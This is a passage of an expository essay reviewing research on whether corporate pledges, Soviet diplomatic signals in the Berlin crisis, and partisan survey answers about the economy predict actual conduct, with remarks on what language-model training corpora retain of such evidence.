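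Vague commitments were also followed by slightly more bad news about the environment the next year. This relationship narrowly missed significance at the 5% level in the full sample but reached it in a smaller one. Companies also made vaguer commitments in years when the news about them was worse, and Bingler and colleagues suggest that they were trying to restore their reputations. But this second test compared news and reports from the same year, so it can't show which came first.

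Emissions are an imperfect measure of conduct, since they fall when a company closes a factory for lack of orders. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) compares companies' climate talk on earnings calls with their emissions, but warns that no emissions figure corresponds exactly to managers' effort. It also does not assume that more climate talk signals a cleaner company, because nobody has shown that using a climate phrase is costly.

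Specific language may be a better guide to a company's conduct than general pledges. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) found that 86.5% of the companies it studied stated explicit climate commitments and 77.6% gave specific, verifiable disclosures. Companies that did both were more likely to set formal targets, especially for reaching net-zero emissions. These targets are also statements, but outsiders can later check whether companies met them. Among companies without an explicit commitment, 42.9% still described specific measures, so companies that stated no goals were not always inactive.

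### The Business Roundtable's statement

The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared in 1997 that the "paramount duty" of managers and directors was to shareholders. Its *Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation*, published on August 19, 2019, instead announced a "fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". It promised to pay employees "fairly" and to treat suppliers "fairly and ethically", but gave no figures or deadlines. Newspapers called the statement a major philosophical shift, and one magazine called it revolutionary.

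Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020), in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, contacted 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that answered, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board of directors. Boards normally vote on major changes of strategy, so Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred that the executives didn't expect the statement to change much. Nearly three quarters of the companies gave no usable answer, but their answers would have to be very different to overturn the result.

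The Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, accepted the finding but disputed its meaning. Most signatories believed they were already running their companies this way, he told the *Financial Times*, "so why would they need to get board approval?" JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive chaired the Roundtable at the time, told the securities regulator that it had followed the statement's principles before publication. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that this is a concession, because a promise to carry on as before doesn't commit a company to change. The statement would still be sincere, and even informative, if the signatories really did treat people better than other companies.

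Company documents changed little over the next two years. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected the governance guidelines of 128 public companies that had signed the statement. These guidelines usually state whose interests directors should serve. In that time, 105 of the companies updated their guidelines, but only nine changed the language about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that named only shareholders. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about the long-term interests of shareholders.

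A company's guidelines may change less than its behaviour. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) point out in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* that almost 70% of the public American companies that signed are incorporated in Delaware, where courts require directors to put shareholders first. A Delaware board can still treat workers better if it believes doing so will pay in the long run. The guidelines therefore count against the idea that the companies adopted a new legal purpose, but they are little evidence of how workers fared.

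### What the signatories did

If Bolten was right, the signatories should have had better records than similar companies even before they signed. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023) tested this in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* using Violation Tracker, a database of penalties above $5,000 from more than 50 federal agencies. They compared 141 signatories with 3,961 other public companies in 2018 and 2020, the years before and after the statement. Because signatories tend to be very large, the researchers weighted the other companies to match them on size, profitability, debt and other financial features.

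| Measure | Signatories compared with weighted peers | Relative improvement after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Any federal violation | 21.2 percentage points more likely | None found |
| Labour violation | 14.3 points more likely | None found |
| Environmental violation | 10.8 points more likely | None found |
| Emissions per dollar of revenue, from own operations and purchased energy | Higher | None found |
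| Emissions by suppliers and customers | No clear difference | None found |
| Spending on lobbying | 4.4 times as much | None found |
| Major settlements over wages or discrimination | No clear difference | None found |

About 54% of the companies in the weighted sample had at least one violation in a given year, so a gap of 21 points is large. Some of it may reflect exposure to inspectors, who have more chances to find violations at a company with hundreds of sites. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched companies on number of employees instead of market value, which makes exposure less likely to be the whole explanation. Most of the fines were small. The median workplace-safety penalty was under $10,000, though the law caps these fines and the harm to workers may be much greater. The lobbying gap shrank substantially when the comparison included only companies that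 lobbied.

There is some evidence that signatories' total emissions fell after 2019, but their emissions per dollar of revenue did not improve compared with their peers'. Raghunandan and Rajgopal conclude that the companies probably changed how much they produced rather than how cleanly.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that signatories were already model employers and careful about pollution. They are weaker evidence about how signatories behaved after signing. That comparison covers 2020 and, in a second version, 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting most businesses, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge that improvements might take longer to appear.

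### Whether a free promise can acquire a cost

Dammann and Lawrence defend the statement as a costly signal. Signing has almost no immediate downside, but a chief executive who signs and then acts against the statement risks public shaming and a reputation for dishonesty. This risk is greater for executives who don't mean what they sign, so they should be more reluctant to sign.

As an invented example, suppose any chief executive gains 3 units of goodwill by signing and loses 10 if shamed for breaking the promise. A sincere signatory has a 10% chance of breaking it and an insincere one a 50% chance. If the public notices every breach, the sincere executive gains 2 on average by signing and the insincere one loses 2, so only the sincere one signs. But if the public notices only one breach in five, the expected loss from shaming falls to 0.2 for the sincere executive and 1 for the insincere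 one. Both now gain by signing, so the signature no longer distinguishes them. The argument therefore depends on somebody comparing the promise with the conduct.

Dammann and Lawrence tested their theory with commercial ESG scores, which rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. In 2019, signatories scored higher than other companies on human rights, resource use, emissions, and treatment of employees and communities. By 2021, their scores for employees and communities had improved more than those of other companies, although the result for employees did not hold up well in further tests. Their environmental scores had not improved more than those of other companies.

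Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that rating agencies scored the signatories above their peers. In earlier work, however, they had found that such scores rise with the amount a company voluntarily discloses and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company says about itself. Dammann and Lawrence reply that investors care about the scores, so a statement that predicts them is useful whether or not they are accurate. But predicting the scores doesn't help a reader who wants to know how a company treats its workers.

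In a test that does not rely on ratings, Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories were nearly two percentage points more likely than other companies to withdraw from Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They take this as a sign of respect for human dignity. Their regressions cover more than 4,000 companies and control for size, debt and industry, but not for whether a company had any Russian business to close, so signatories may have withdrawn more often simply because they had more business there.

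Earnings calls, on which managers present results and take questions from analysts, provide better evidence that corporate talk can predict action. Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite a study by Chava, Du and Malakar (2021), who found that discussion of environmental topics on these calls preceded a fall in toxic releases, and that discussion of social topics preceded better reviews from employees. Raghunandan and Rajgopal suggest that such talk is often a response to an analyst's question, which leaves less room for self-promotion than a prepared statement.

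Critics also used the statement as a standard for judging the companies that signed it. Fortune (2020) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the companies to prove their commitment by making the reforms in her Accountable Capitalism Act, while Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed the statement as "empty words". Shareholders submitted 42 proposals to 26 of the signatory companies, asking them, for example, to put employees on the board or to link executives' pay to the treatment of stakeholders. All 26 resisted. Seventeen said explicitly that they already followed the statement's principles, and none agreed that signing it required a change. Critics could embarrass the signatories, but Bebchuk and Tallarita found no case in which critics could make a company keep its pledge.

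### What a corpus keeps of a pledge

The Roundtable's statement, the press release, and dozens of news articles and opinion pieces gave the same promise in different words, so removing duplicates from training data would leave many of them in.

The evidence about conduct is far more scattered. Raghunandan and Rajgopal had to match the list of signatories to financial databases by hand before they could add penalties, lobbying reports and emissions. Bebchuk and Tallarita gathered more than 600 documents manually and used a web archive to recover old versions of the guidelines. Companies don't announce that they have left their guidelines unchanged, so researchers can detect this only by comparing versions. Some of the conduct is not on record. Only about a fifth of the American companies in the emissions database that Raghunandan and Rajgopal used had disclosed their own figures, though disclosure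 was much more common among large companies like the signatories. The database's compilers estimated the rest.

In this case, the studies connect the promise to the companies' conduct, and their findings have spread beyond academic journals. A letter to the Roundtable from SFOF (2024), a group of American state financial officers who object to the statement for neglecting shareholders, repeats the finding that 47 of 48 companies had signed without board approval. A language model trained on such material could learn that this pledge is contested.

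Few other pledges attract this much scrutiny. For ordinary companies' climate commitments, a model's training text is more likely to include nearly all the pledges and few of the failures, as in the earlier invented example. The evidence on earnings calls suggests that discounting all corporate promises equally would be a mistake. Specific wording and the setting in which a company spoke are visible in text, and either might indicate how much to discount a pledge. It is uncertain how much they would help, because the climate index predicted emissions only weakly.

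### Press releases written with language models

Companies now write many of their statements with the help of language models. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 537,413 corporate press releases using a statistical method that compares whole collections of documents. They estimated that by the end of 2023, language models had generated or substantially modified about 24% of the text on the distribution service Newswire and about 16% on PRNewswire, which tends to serve larger companies. The same method flagged 2% to 3% of press-release text from before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which indicates its false-positive rate.

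The machine-written share of text in press releases from United Nations country teams reached 13.7% in the third quarter of 2024. In complaints that American consumers filed about financial companies, it was 17.7% in August 2024, so some of the text that criticises companies is also machine-written.

All these estimates stopped rising quickly after 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that adoption may have levelled off, but also that text from newer models may be harder to detect. Their data end in September 2024, and the true share could be considerably higher now.

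As a result, a company's wording will probably reveal less about it in later corpora. A vague sentence might reflect the company's wish to avoid commitment or just a language model's habits. Liang and colleagues note that generic machine-written language could also suit a company that wants to withhold sensitive information. Precise-sounding detail has become easier to produce as well, and companies have a reason to produce it if investors use software to score their reports. Bingler and colleagues cite research by Cao and others (2021) showing that companies already adjust their wording for software that reads it.

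A model trained on these releases will also learn partly from the output of earlier models. Developers can't use Liang and colleagues' method to label or remove that text, because the method estimates the share of such text in a whole collection but doesn't identify which releases contain it.

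## Public threats, private messages and military moves in the Berlin crisis

In an international crisis, a government may threaten its adversary in a speech, send it a private message or move military forces. The private messages usually stay secret, so researchers can seldom compare how much the adversary learned from each kind of signal. The Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 is an exception, because the American government has declassified almost all its records of the crisis. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min, 2018) uses these records to estimate which Soviet signals most affected the White House.

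### Two ultimatums and a wall

After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union divided Berlin into sectors. The three Western sectors became West Berlin, which lay more than 100 miles inside communist East Germany and depended on routes across its territory.

In November 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their forces from West Berlin. If they didn't, the Soviet Union would give East Germany control of the access routes to the city, which East Germany might then close. The Western powers refused, and by May 1959 Khrushchev had withdrawn the ultimatum. He issued another at a summit with President Kennedy in June 1961, threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany that would cut off Western access.

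That August, East Germany closed the border within the city and began to build the Berlin Wall. In October, Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart at the Checkpoint Charlie border crossing before both sides pulled back. Talks in 1962 failed, but the most dangerous period had passed by the end of 1963. Khrushchev never signed the separate treaty.

American officials knew a good deal about Soviet weapons but were much less sure how willing Khrushchev was to use force to get his way in Berlin.

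### The cost of backing down in public

Every leader in such a dispute gains from appearing determined, so rivals have little reason to believe a leader who merely claims to be. The political scientist James Fearon proposed that a public threat can still be credible, because voters punish a leader who makes one and then backs down. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. A leader who expects to back down therefore has more reason to avoid a public threat than one who is ready to fight.

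Fearon called this "tying hands" and contrasted it with "sinking costs", which means spending resources immediately, for example by moving troops. According to Katagiri and Min, the theory is usually read to mean that public threats should be at least as credible as military actions, and that private messages should be the least credible.

The evidence for audience costs is mixed. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel 2023) reviews early tests that supported the theory and later work that did not. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser, for example, found little sign that democracies have an advantage in making threats, although Fearon had expected voters to make democratic leaders' threats more credible. Historical research also suggests that leaders rarely make the explicit threats the theory requires. They often prefer vague public statements that leave them room to change course.

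### Messages meant for one reader

Katagiri and Min argue that a signal's effect also depends on whether anyone notices and understands it. American monitors recorded more than 10,700 public Soviet items about Berlin during the crisis, but senior officials had little time to consider them. The National Security Council met 172 times between 1958 and November 1963 and explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin at only 13 of those meetings.

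Public statements also have several audiences. A speech by Khrushchev might be meant for his own party, East Germany, neutral countries or Washington, and American officials could not be sure which. A private message has one intended reader, and in October 1961 Kennedy welcomed an exchange of secret letters with Khrushchev because they could be "free from the polemics of the 'cold war' debate".

This explains why a private message might be easier to understand, but not why an adversary should believe it. One reason, proposed by the political scientist Anne Sartori, is that a government caught bluffing will find it harder to bargain later. *Roundtable XI-16* (Maddux, Hall and colleagues, 2020) discusses further reasons from Robert Trager's book *Diplomacy*. For example, a government that insists on its full demand may lose the chance to compromise, so one that would happily compromise has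 reason not to insist.

In 1859, Austria privately rejected a proposal that it and the kingdom of Piedmont-Sardinia both pull back from a military confrontation. The British ambassador to Austria concluded that there was "not the smallest hope" of Austria agreeing to such a compromise. Austria gave up nothing by sending this private message, but bluffing would have been a serious risk.

### Turning documents into weekly counts

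Katagiri and Min collected more than 18,000 documents, and used newspaper reports to identify military actions.

| What they measured | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public statements by the Soviet Union and East Germany | Translations by an American service that monitored foreign radio and press agencies | 10,715 documents |
| Private statements by Soviet officials | Classified State Department telegrams and records of conversations | 3,977 documents |
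| American perceptions of Soviet resolve | White House papers filed under "Berlin" | 3,726 documents |
| Hostile military actions | *New York Times* articles | 91 events |

The researchers split the documents into about 36,900 segments of up to 300 words and labelled 1,909 of them by hand. In Soviet statements, they marked whether the segment expressed a willingness to use force over Berlin, including by cutting off access. They counted implicit threats too, such as a public warning in August 1961 that attackers would be "destroyed on their own territory". In White House papers, they marked whether officials seemed concerned about Soviet resolve.

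Katagiri and Min then trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines many decision trees, to predict these labels from the words in each segment. They used it to label the remaining segments, counting any with a predicted probability above 0.5. On hand-labelled segments, the model was right about 80% of the time.

To find hostile actions, the researchers read 1,601 newspaper articles containing words such as "seize" and "raid". In 81 of the 91 actions they found, Soviet or East German forces stopped or detained military convoys or transports. The other ten were seven nuclear or missile tests, the building of the Wall, a blockade and the shooting down of a plane. The typical "costly action" in this study was therefore a delayed convoy, though such delays directly challenged Western access to the city.

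### Which signals affected the White House

The main statistical model predicts how many White House documents expressed concern about Soviet resolve each week, which was about 2.5 on average. Because concern tends to persist, the model accounts for the previous seven weeks. It estimates how much the count rose with each additional public threat, private threat or hostile action. The estimates below cover only statements by high-ranking officials and control for American elections, other disputes between the two countries and the change of president in 1961.

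| One additional signal | Change in the same week | Total change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +4.5% | +11.6% |
| Private threat | +2.1% | +5.4% |
| Public threat | +1.1% | +2.8% |

These figures come from Katagiri and Min's manuscript of April 2018. The estimates in the published article differ, but the three kinds of signal rank in the same order. All the effects are small. About 20 more private threats from high-ranking officials would produce one more worried White House document in the same week. The estimate for public threats is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

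Public statements also varied more than private ones in how threatening they were. The variance of the predicted probabilities was 0.029 for high-ranking officials' public statements and 0.019 for their private ones. Katagiri and Min interpret the extra variation as noise from addressing several audiences.

But changes in a government's tone can also show when danger is growing. At the height of the crisis, from June to November 1961, the average predicted probability for public statements rose from 0.31 to 0.37. For private statements it rose only from 0.46 to 0.48, which could have been chance. On this measure, high-ranking officials were more threatening in private throughout, but their public statements better indicated when the crisis was at its worst.

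### Doubts about the ranking

The advantage of private over public threats is less certain than it appears in the table. For high-ranking officials, the private estimate falls within the margin of error of the public one. The difference is clearer when the model includes officials of every rank.

The random forest was also less reliable on public statements. It sorted segments into threatening and not threatening, and correctly labelled 88% of the segments in one category but only 50% in the other. Random labelling errors tend to make an effect look smaller than it is, so they may partly explain the weak result for public threats.

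Berlin is not a strong test of audience costs. Khrushchev did not face competitive elections, so the domestic penalty for backing down that Fearon described would have been weaker for him than for Kennedy. The result provides little evidence of how Soviet leaders interpreted American threats.

Katagiri and Min's main analysis found that actions had the largest estimated effect, but their own checks weaken that finding. When they replaced their list of actions with an older database of international events, a hostile action had a smaller estimated effect than a high-ranking official's private threat. They consider the database less reliable because it does not give its sources and omits some important events, including the 15-hour detention of two American convoys in October 1963.

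In another check, they compared White House concern each week with signals from the week before. Private threats still predicted concern, but actions no longer had a statistically significant effect once the controls were included. Officials may have reacted to actions within days.

Timing can't establish what caused the concern, since Soviet threats and worried memos could both result from the same tense week. The private statements and the White House papers may also overlap. An August 1961 White House document that Katagiri and Min give as an example largely repeats what Khrushchev had said in a private conversation. The method would count such a document as evidence of concern even if its author was only passing on the message.

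### What officials perceived and what Khrushchev intended

The study measures what impressed American officials, which may differ from what Soviet leaders intended. In September 1962, the American embassy in Moscow reported on a long conversation between Khrushchev and the West German ambassador. The ambassador believed afterward that Khrushchev would sign the treaty with East Germany soon after the American elections that November. This private message was unusually precise, and the random forest gave it a 71% probability of expressing resolve. Khrushchev did not sign the treaty as the ambassador expected. He may have been bluffing, or he may have changed his mind after the Cuban Missile Crisis in October.

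The first public ultimatum was misleading in a different way. Katagiri and Min cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who concluded from primary documents that it was "ninety percent improvisation".

Actions can mislead too. During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to show resolve. Katagiri and Min report that many Soviet leaders thought the alert was meant to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

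A further gap separates what officials wrote from what they believed. In a roundtable published by Maddux and colleagues, Sartori warns that officials also write memos to win support for a policy or look good. She was discussing British diplomats, but White House advisers had similar reasons to exaggerate or play down a threat. Even a secret memo can therefore have some of the faults of a public statement, though its author has fewer audiences to please.

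### Evidence from other crises

Diplomacy has a larger role in Trager's British records, which are papers that the Foreign Office circulated to ministers, officials and the monarch between 1855 and 1914. Maddux and colleagues report that the people who wrote these papers drew conclusions about other powers' intentions from diplomacy much more often than from military factors such as weapons building.

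This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Berlin result. Trager counted how often officials relied on each kind of evidence, whereas Katagiri and Min estimated the effect of one additional signal. If statements are much more common than military actions, they can account for most of the conclusions even when each statement has less effect. Sartori also notes that Foreign Office staff may have written more about diplomatic information because handling it was their job.

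Framel's master's thesis on the Cuban Missile Crisis, which relies on close reading instead of statistics, partly supports Katagiri and Min. Framel found that private signals were sometimes meaningful and that Kennedy and Khrushchev each thought the other was more candid in private. But both leaders struggled to make their intentions credible through either channel.

Framel disputes Katagiri and Min's assumption that private diplomacy operates in the shadow of costly actions, arguing that private diplomacy can be costly too. For example, a government that makes a secret concession risks having its adversary reveal it. Framel also found only limited differences between the public and private signals in the Cuban case. When public and private signals mostly agree, someone who has only the public statements misses less than the Berlin study would suggest.

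### When private talk becomes public

The public statements about Berlin were already online as searchable text when Katagiri and Min began. They had to photograph the private statements and the White House papers at archives in Maryland, Kansas and Massachusetts, then convert the images to text. Many of these documents had become public only in the previous two decades, and the government released a large group of highly sensitive ones in 2011, fifty years after East Germany began building the Wall.

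Censorship is unlikely to have distorted the collection much, since fewer than 1% of the declassified documents had passages removed. But the collection can include only conversations that somebody wrote down and an archive kept. Katagiri and Min also left out the few handwritten papers. The Soviet side of the private talks comes mostly from American diplomats' summaries, so it reflects what those diplomats understood and thought worth reporting.

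During an ongoing crisis, a language model would usually have only public statements, reported actions and any leaked private messages. If the Berlin result applies more widely, private messages are clearer signals than public statements, and the model would lack most of them.

Human readers of the news have the same difficulty. In a 2018 account of the study, Min argues that people had exaggerated the danger that President Trump's hostile tweets would commit the United States to war with North Korea. Other members of the administration were making more measured public statements, and Min considers troop deployments and joint exercises with South Korea more important to American credibility. The administration was also pursuing private diplomacy. Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, had secretly travelled to North Korea, though news of that trip came out within weeks.

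## Households whose economic forecasts change with the president

People who answer surveys about the economy gain almost nothing from being believed, unlike analysts, companies and governments, but their answers can still be a poor guide to what they will do. When an American election changes the president's party, supporters of the winner tell interviewers that the economy will improve, and supporters of the loser say it will get worse. Researchers have compared these answers with card payments, car registrations and shop sales to see whether spending changes too.

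### Optimism without extra spending

Opinions about the economy swung widely after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2023) found no matching shift in household spending in *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending*. Their spending figures are administrative data, which businesses and public agencies record for their own purposes, so the figures don't depend on survey answers.

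Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou (2015), in *Government Economic Policy, Sentiments, and Consumption*, had already developed the method using the four elections from 2000 to 2012. They started with the University of Michigan's consumer survey, which interviews about 500 people a month. They matched each person to a county, and each county to its votes, credit card spending and new car purchases. A county's politics predicts whether an election will please or disappoint its residents, so they could check whether spending rose where people were pleased.

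Survey respondents were asked whether the government was doing a good job of controlling inflation and unemployment. The estimates imply that when the presidency changed parties, approval in a county where everybody voted against the winner would have fallen by 1.4 standard deviations relative to a county where everybody voted for the winner, which is a very large shift. The shift happened right after the 2000 and 2008 elections, but not after those of 2004 and 2012, when the president's party stayed in power. Incomes, taxes and government benefits did not grow differently in Republican and Democratic counties after the two changes of party, so real gains and losses are unlikely to explain the shift.

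After 2008, people in counties that had opposed Barack Obama became less likely to say they planned to buy a car, but their purchases did not change. Mian and colleagues could rule out, at the 5% level, that a one-standard-deviation rise in optimism increased growth in credit card spending by more than 3.4 percentage points, or growth in new car sales by more than seven points. These limits rule out a boom or a slump, but a modest effect is still possible.

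Donald Trump's victory in 2016 provided a stronger test. Chicago Booth's *Trump supporters say they're optimistic. They're not spending* describes a 2017 version of the research, in which the swing in optimism was eight to nine times as large as after George W. Bush's election in 2000 and three to four times as large as after Obama's in 2008. By June 2017, people in counties that had voted heavily for Trump were still not buying more cars, yet Republicans told the pollster Gallup that they were spending 6% more. Either they were exaggerating, or they had spent the money on things the county records did not cover.

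### Studies that find a difference

The political scientists Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber (2009) compared taxable sales by county and quarter, and found that spending after presidential elections did depend on which party the county favoured. But when McGrath (2017) reanalysed their data in *Economic Behavior and the Partisan Perceptual Screen*, the relationship disappeared without the observations from Texas in 1996.

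Kamdar and Ray (2024), in *Polarized Expectations, Polarized Consumption*, used more detailed records. For 2016, they combined spending and votes by zip code, usually a much smaller area than a county, and found higher spending in more Republican areas in the weeks after the election. For 2020, they used purchases by individual households whose party they knew. Republicans' spending fell relative to Democrats' after Joe Biden won, but this evidence is weaker because the two groups' spending had already diverged when the pandemic began that March.

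In *Do Partisans Make Different Investment Decisions When Their Party is in Power?*, Krupenkin, Hill and Rothschild (2021) studied 222,457 Bing users who had stated their party in an online poll. They compared searches for houses and cars on the same dates in 2016 and 2017, because sales of both are seasonal. Democrats searched less for both after Trump's victory, while Republicans' searches didn't change. The drop in house searches was about half the usual seasonal change between early January and late July. In New York State, new car registrations also rose more in Republican zip codes than in Democratic ones.

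| Study | Elections | Measure of behaviour | Difference between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mian and colleagues | 2000, 2008, 2016 | County credit card spending and new cars | None detected |
| Gerber and Huber | Several, including 1996 | County taxable sales by quarter | Yes, but dependent on one state in one year |
| Kamdar and Ray | 2016, 2020 | Mostly everyday purchases, by zip code or household | Yes, more clearly in 2016 |
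| Krupenkin and colleagues | 2016 | Web searches, and new cars in New York | Yes |

Some of these results are compatible. Kamdar and Ray mainly observed spending on goods that don't last long, which a household can increase for a few weeks without taking on a car loan. County-level data also make small differences hard to detect. If the winner's supporters spent 2% more and the loser's supporters 2% less, the gap between them would be four points, but the gap between a county that voted 60% for the winner and one that voted 40% would be only 0.8 points. A statistical model can estimate the larger gap from the smaller one, but a few factory closures could hide a difference between counties that small.

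The results on cars after 2016 are harder to reconcile, because both teams used registrations. Krupenkin and colleagues covered only one state but followed it until November 2017, five months longer than the other team. The online house searches they studied are weaker evidence than purchases, since people can look at houses online without spending anything.

### The national economy and one's own job

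People may change their forecasts for the country but not for themselves, which could explain the missing spending. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026) examined this across the 12 American presidential elections from 1980 to 2024 in a Bank of Canada working paper, *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*. They paired questions about the country with similar questions about the respondent, such as the chance that national unemployment will rise and the chance that the respondent will lose their job.

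After the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, the winners' supporters lowered their estimates of the chance that unemployment would rise by 7.4, 7.7 and 11.2 percentage points relative to the losers' supporters. Their estimates of their own risk of losing a job changed little, and only the 2024 change was statistically significant, at the lenient 10% level. Reported spending did not shift along party lines around the 2016 and 2020 elections.

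Households' forecasts of their income in dollars didn't jump after elections, but their forecasts of income after inflation did, because people expect lower inflation under a president they support. A question about someone's own finances can therefore get a partisan answer if answering it also requires forecasting the national economy.

Koh and colleagues had to infer most respondents' party from characteristics such as age, education and region. Where they could check these inferences against stated affiliation, only 56.7% were right on average. Such errors could have hidden a small shift in personal expectations, but they don't easily explain why the national forecasts moved so much more, because the researchers used the same party labels for both.

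In Kamdar and Ray's analysis, answers about the country and about personal finances both reflect a single underlying level of optimism, which reverses when the White House changes hands. This seems to contradict the split between the two kinds of answer, but they can move together by different amounts. Koh and colleagues found that a general index of personal sentiment swung less than the national one.

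The studies also differ on how much party matters overall. Kamdar and Ray found that party explained about a third of the variation in optimism in recent years, up from about a tenth in the mid-2000s. Koh and colleagues attribute no more than 10% of the disagreement in national forecasts to partisan factors, and a larger share to differences in people's own circumstances. They also found that partisan gaps were already pronounced in the 1980s.

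### Cheering, irrelevance and weak belief

There are three reasons why partisans might predict a boom but not spend more. They might give an answer they don't believe to support their side. They might sincerely expect the national economy to improve but see little connection with their own jobs and bills. Or they might think a boom is likely but not be confident enough to act on it.

Koh and colleagues tested the idea that national forecasts have little effect on household budgets, using a standard economic model in which people save more when they fear unemployment. When the simulated households treated the national forecast as their own risk of losing a job, their spending changed far more than survey respondents had reported. When they used their personal forecasts instead, their spending changed modestly, close to what respondents had reported. This suggests that people don't base their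 budgets on their national forecasts, but it doesn't show that those forecasts are sincere, because households would also ignore a forecast they had made up.

*Economic Evaluations and Partisan Faultfinding* found that party influenced people's economic assessments more when the question was about the nation and when the survey contained other political questions. The article interprets this as respondents cheering for their party rather than reporting what they believe. But political questions might also remind people of the president and influence their honest guesses.

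Search records are evidence of what people sincerely believe, because people searching for houses have no audience to impress. Krupenkin and colleagues conclude from the fall in Democrats' searches that partisan survey answers reflect real differences in belief. At least some Democrats seem to have been sincerely pessimistic about the economy and to have applied that pessimism to their own plans.

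### Paying people to be accurate

Another way to detect cheering is to pay people for accurate forecasts, since an answer they don't believe will probably earn them less.

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans in September 2024 and a similar number in March 2025, asking them to forecast inflation over the next year. About half of the second group had also taken the first survey. Some participants would receive a fixed $4 a year later, while others could earn up to $10 depending on the accuracy of a forecast. The table compares people who were paid for the accuracy of their initial forecast with those who were not.

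| Forecast of inflation | Democrats, unpaid | Republicans, unpaid | Democrats, paid | Republicans, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, average | 2.1% | 7.3% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| September 2024, median | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, average | 14.9% | −1.6% | 6.3% | −0.6% |
| March 2025, median | 5.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% |

Rholes and Wabitsch measured the gap between the parties as the area between the cumulative distribution curves of their forecasts. Payment reduced that area by 75% in September and 66% in March. They conclude that most of the partisan disagreement about inflation is cheap talk.

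Payment had a smaller effect on median forecasts than on averages. In March, it narrowed the gap between the median Democrat and the median Republican from 3.2 points to 2.0, or by just over a third. Much of the larger effect on averages came from a fall in extreme answers, some of which may have been careless. Independents, who have no party to favor, also lowered their average forecast in September, from 8.4% to 3.4%, when they were paid for accuracy. But carelessness doesn't easily explain why payment had its largest effect on Republicans under Biden and on Democrats under Trump.

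In another experiment, paying people for correct forecasts had almost no effect on the partisan gap. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the political scientist Matthew Graham recruited more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 to forecast economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released. Without a reward, Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats. Among those offered $2 for a correct forecast, the gap was 0.38, and the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

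Graham's participants did try harder when they were paid, taking longer and looking up more information. He also asked them to write down their thoughts before answering, and payment barely changed what they wrote. He concludes that the gap was mostly genuine.

The experiments differed in ways that could explain some of the disagreement. Rholes and Wabitsch asked only about inflation and paid more for closer forecasts, while Graham asked about three statistics and paid only for the correct figure. His participants' answers about inflation were also less stable over time, so inflation forecasts may be unusually easy to shift.

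Even if payment changed people's answers a lot, that wouldn't prove they had been lying. Graham points out that biased reasoning can also distort an answer as someone works it out, and a reward might make that reasoning more even-handed. This explanation would fit weakly held beliefs, which a few dollars could be enough to change. Dolan reports that answers to general questions such as "How is the economy doing?" were more stable than guesses about specific statistics, so people may have a fairly settled feeling about the economy but come up with the numbers on the spot.

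Cheering therefore probably exaggerates the partisan gap, at least for inflation, but doesn't create all of it. The evidence is less clear on whether people consider their sincere forecasts irrelevant to their budgets or hold their forecasts too weakly to act on them. To find out, researchers would need to record each person's confidence in their forecast and then track that person's spending.

### Forecasts, intentions and purchases

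A Republican's prediction in early 2025 that unemployment would fall was good evidence of party loyalty but poor evidence of any plan to buy a car. The same person's statements about their own risk of losing their job would have been more useful for predicting their spending.

People's stated plans deserve more weight than their forecasts for the national economy, but they also change with politics. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pocketbook politics* describes another study by Gerber and Huber, who surveyed 2,000 voters before and after the Democrats won Congress in 2006. Democrats raised their planned spending on future holidays by an average of $286, from $1,400, while Republicans lowered theirs. The voters were planning how to spend their own money, but stating a plan didn't commit them to a trip. Car-buying plans also changed after 2008 while purchases did not, which is another reason to be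 cautious about stated plans.

A language model could accurately simulate the partisan swing in households' economic forecasts and still mislead a retailer that used the simulated survey answers to predict sales.

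## State-scripted news in the training data of language models

The four cases so far were about people and institutions. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues examined language models directly. Over six studies, they searched a public training corpus for Chinese state news, measured its effect on a small model's answers, and compared commercial models' answers in different languages.

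The Chinese Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies write some news articles and direct newspapers to print them. Both party and commercial papers carry these scripts, so readers may not know who wrote them. Waight and colleagues collected 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that earlier research had identified as scripted. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and shows approved news. Both collections are state-coordinated media, meaning news that a government has scripted or selected, whoever publishes it.

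### Copies across the Chinese web

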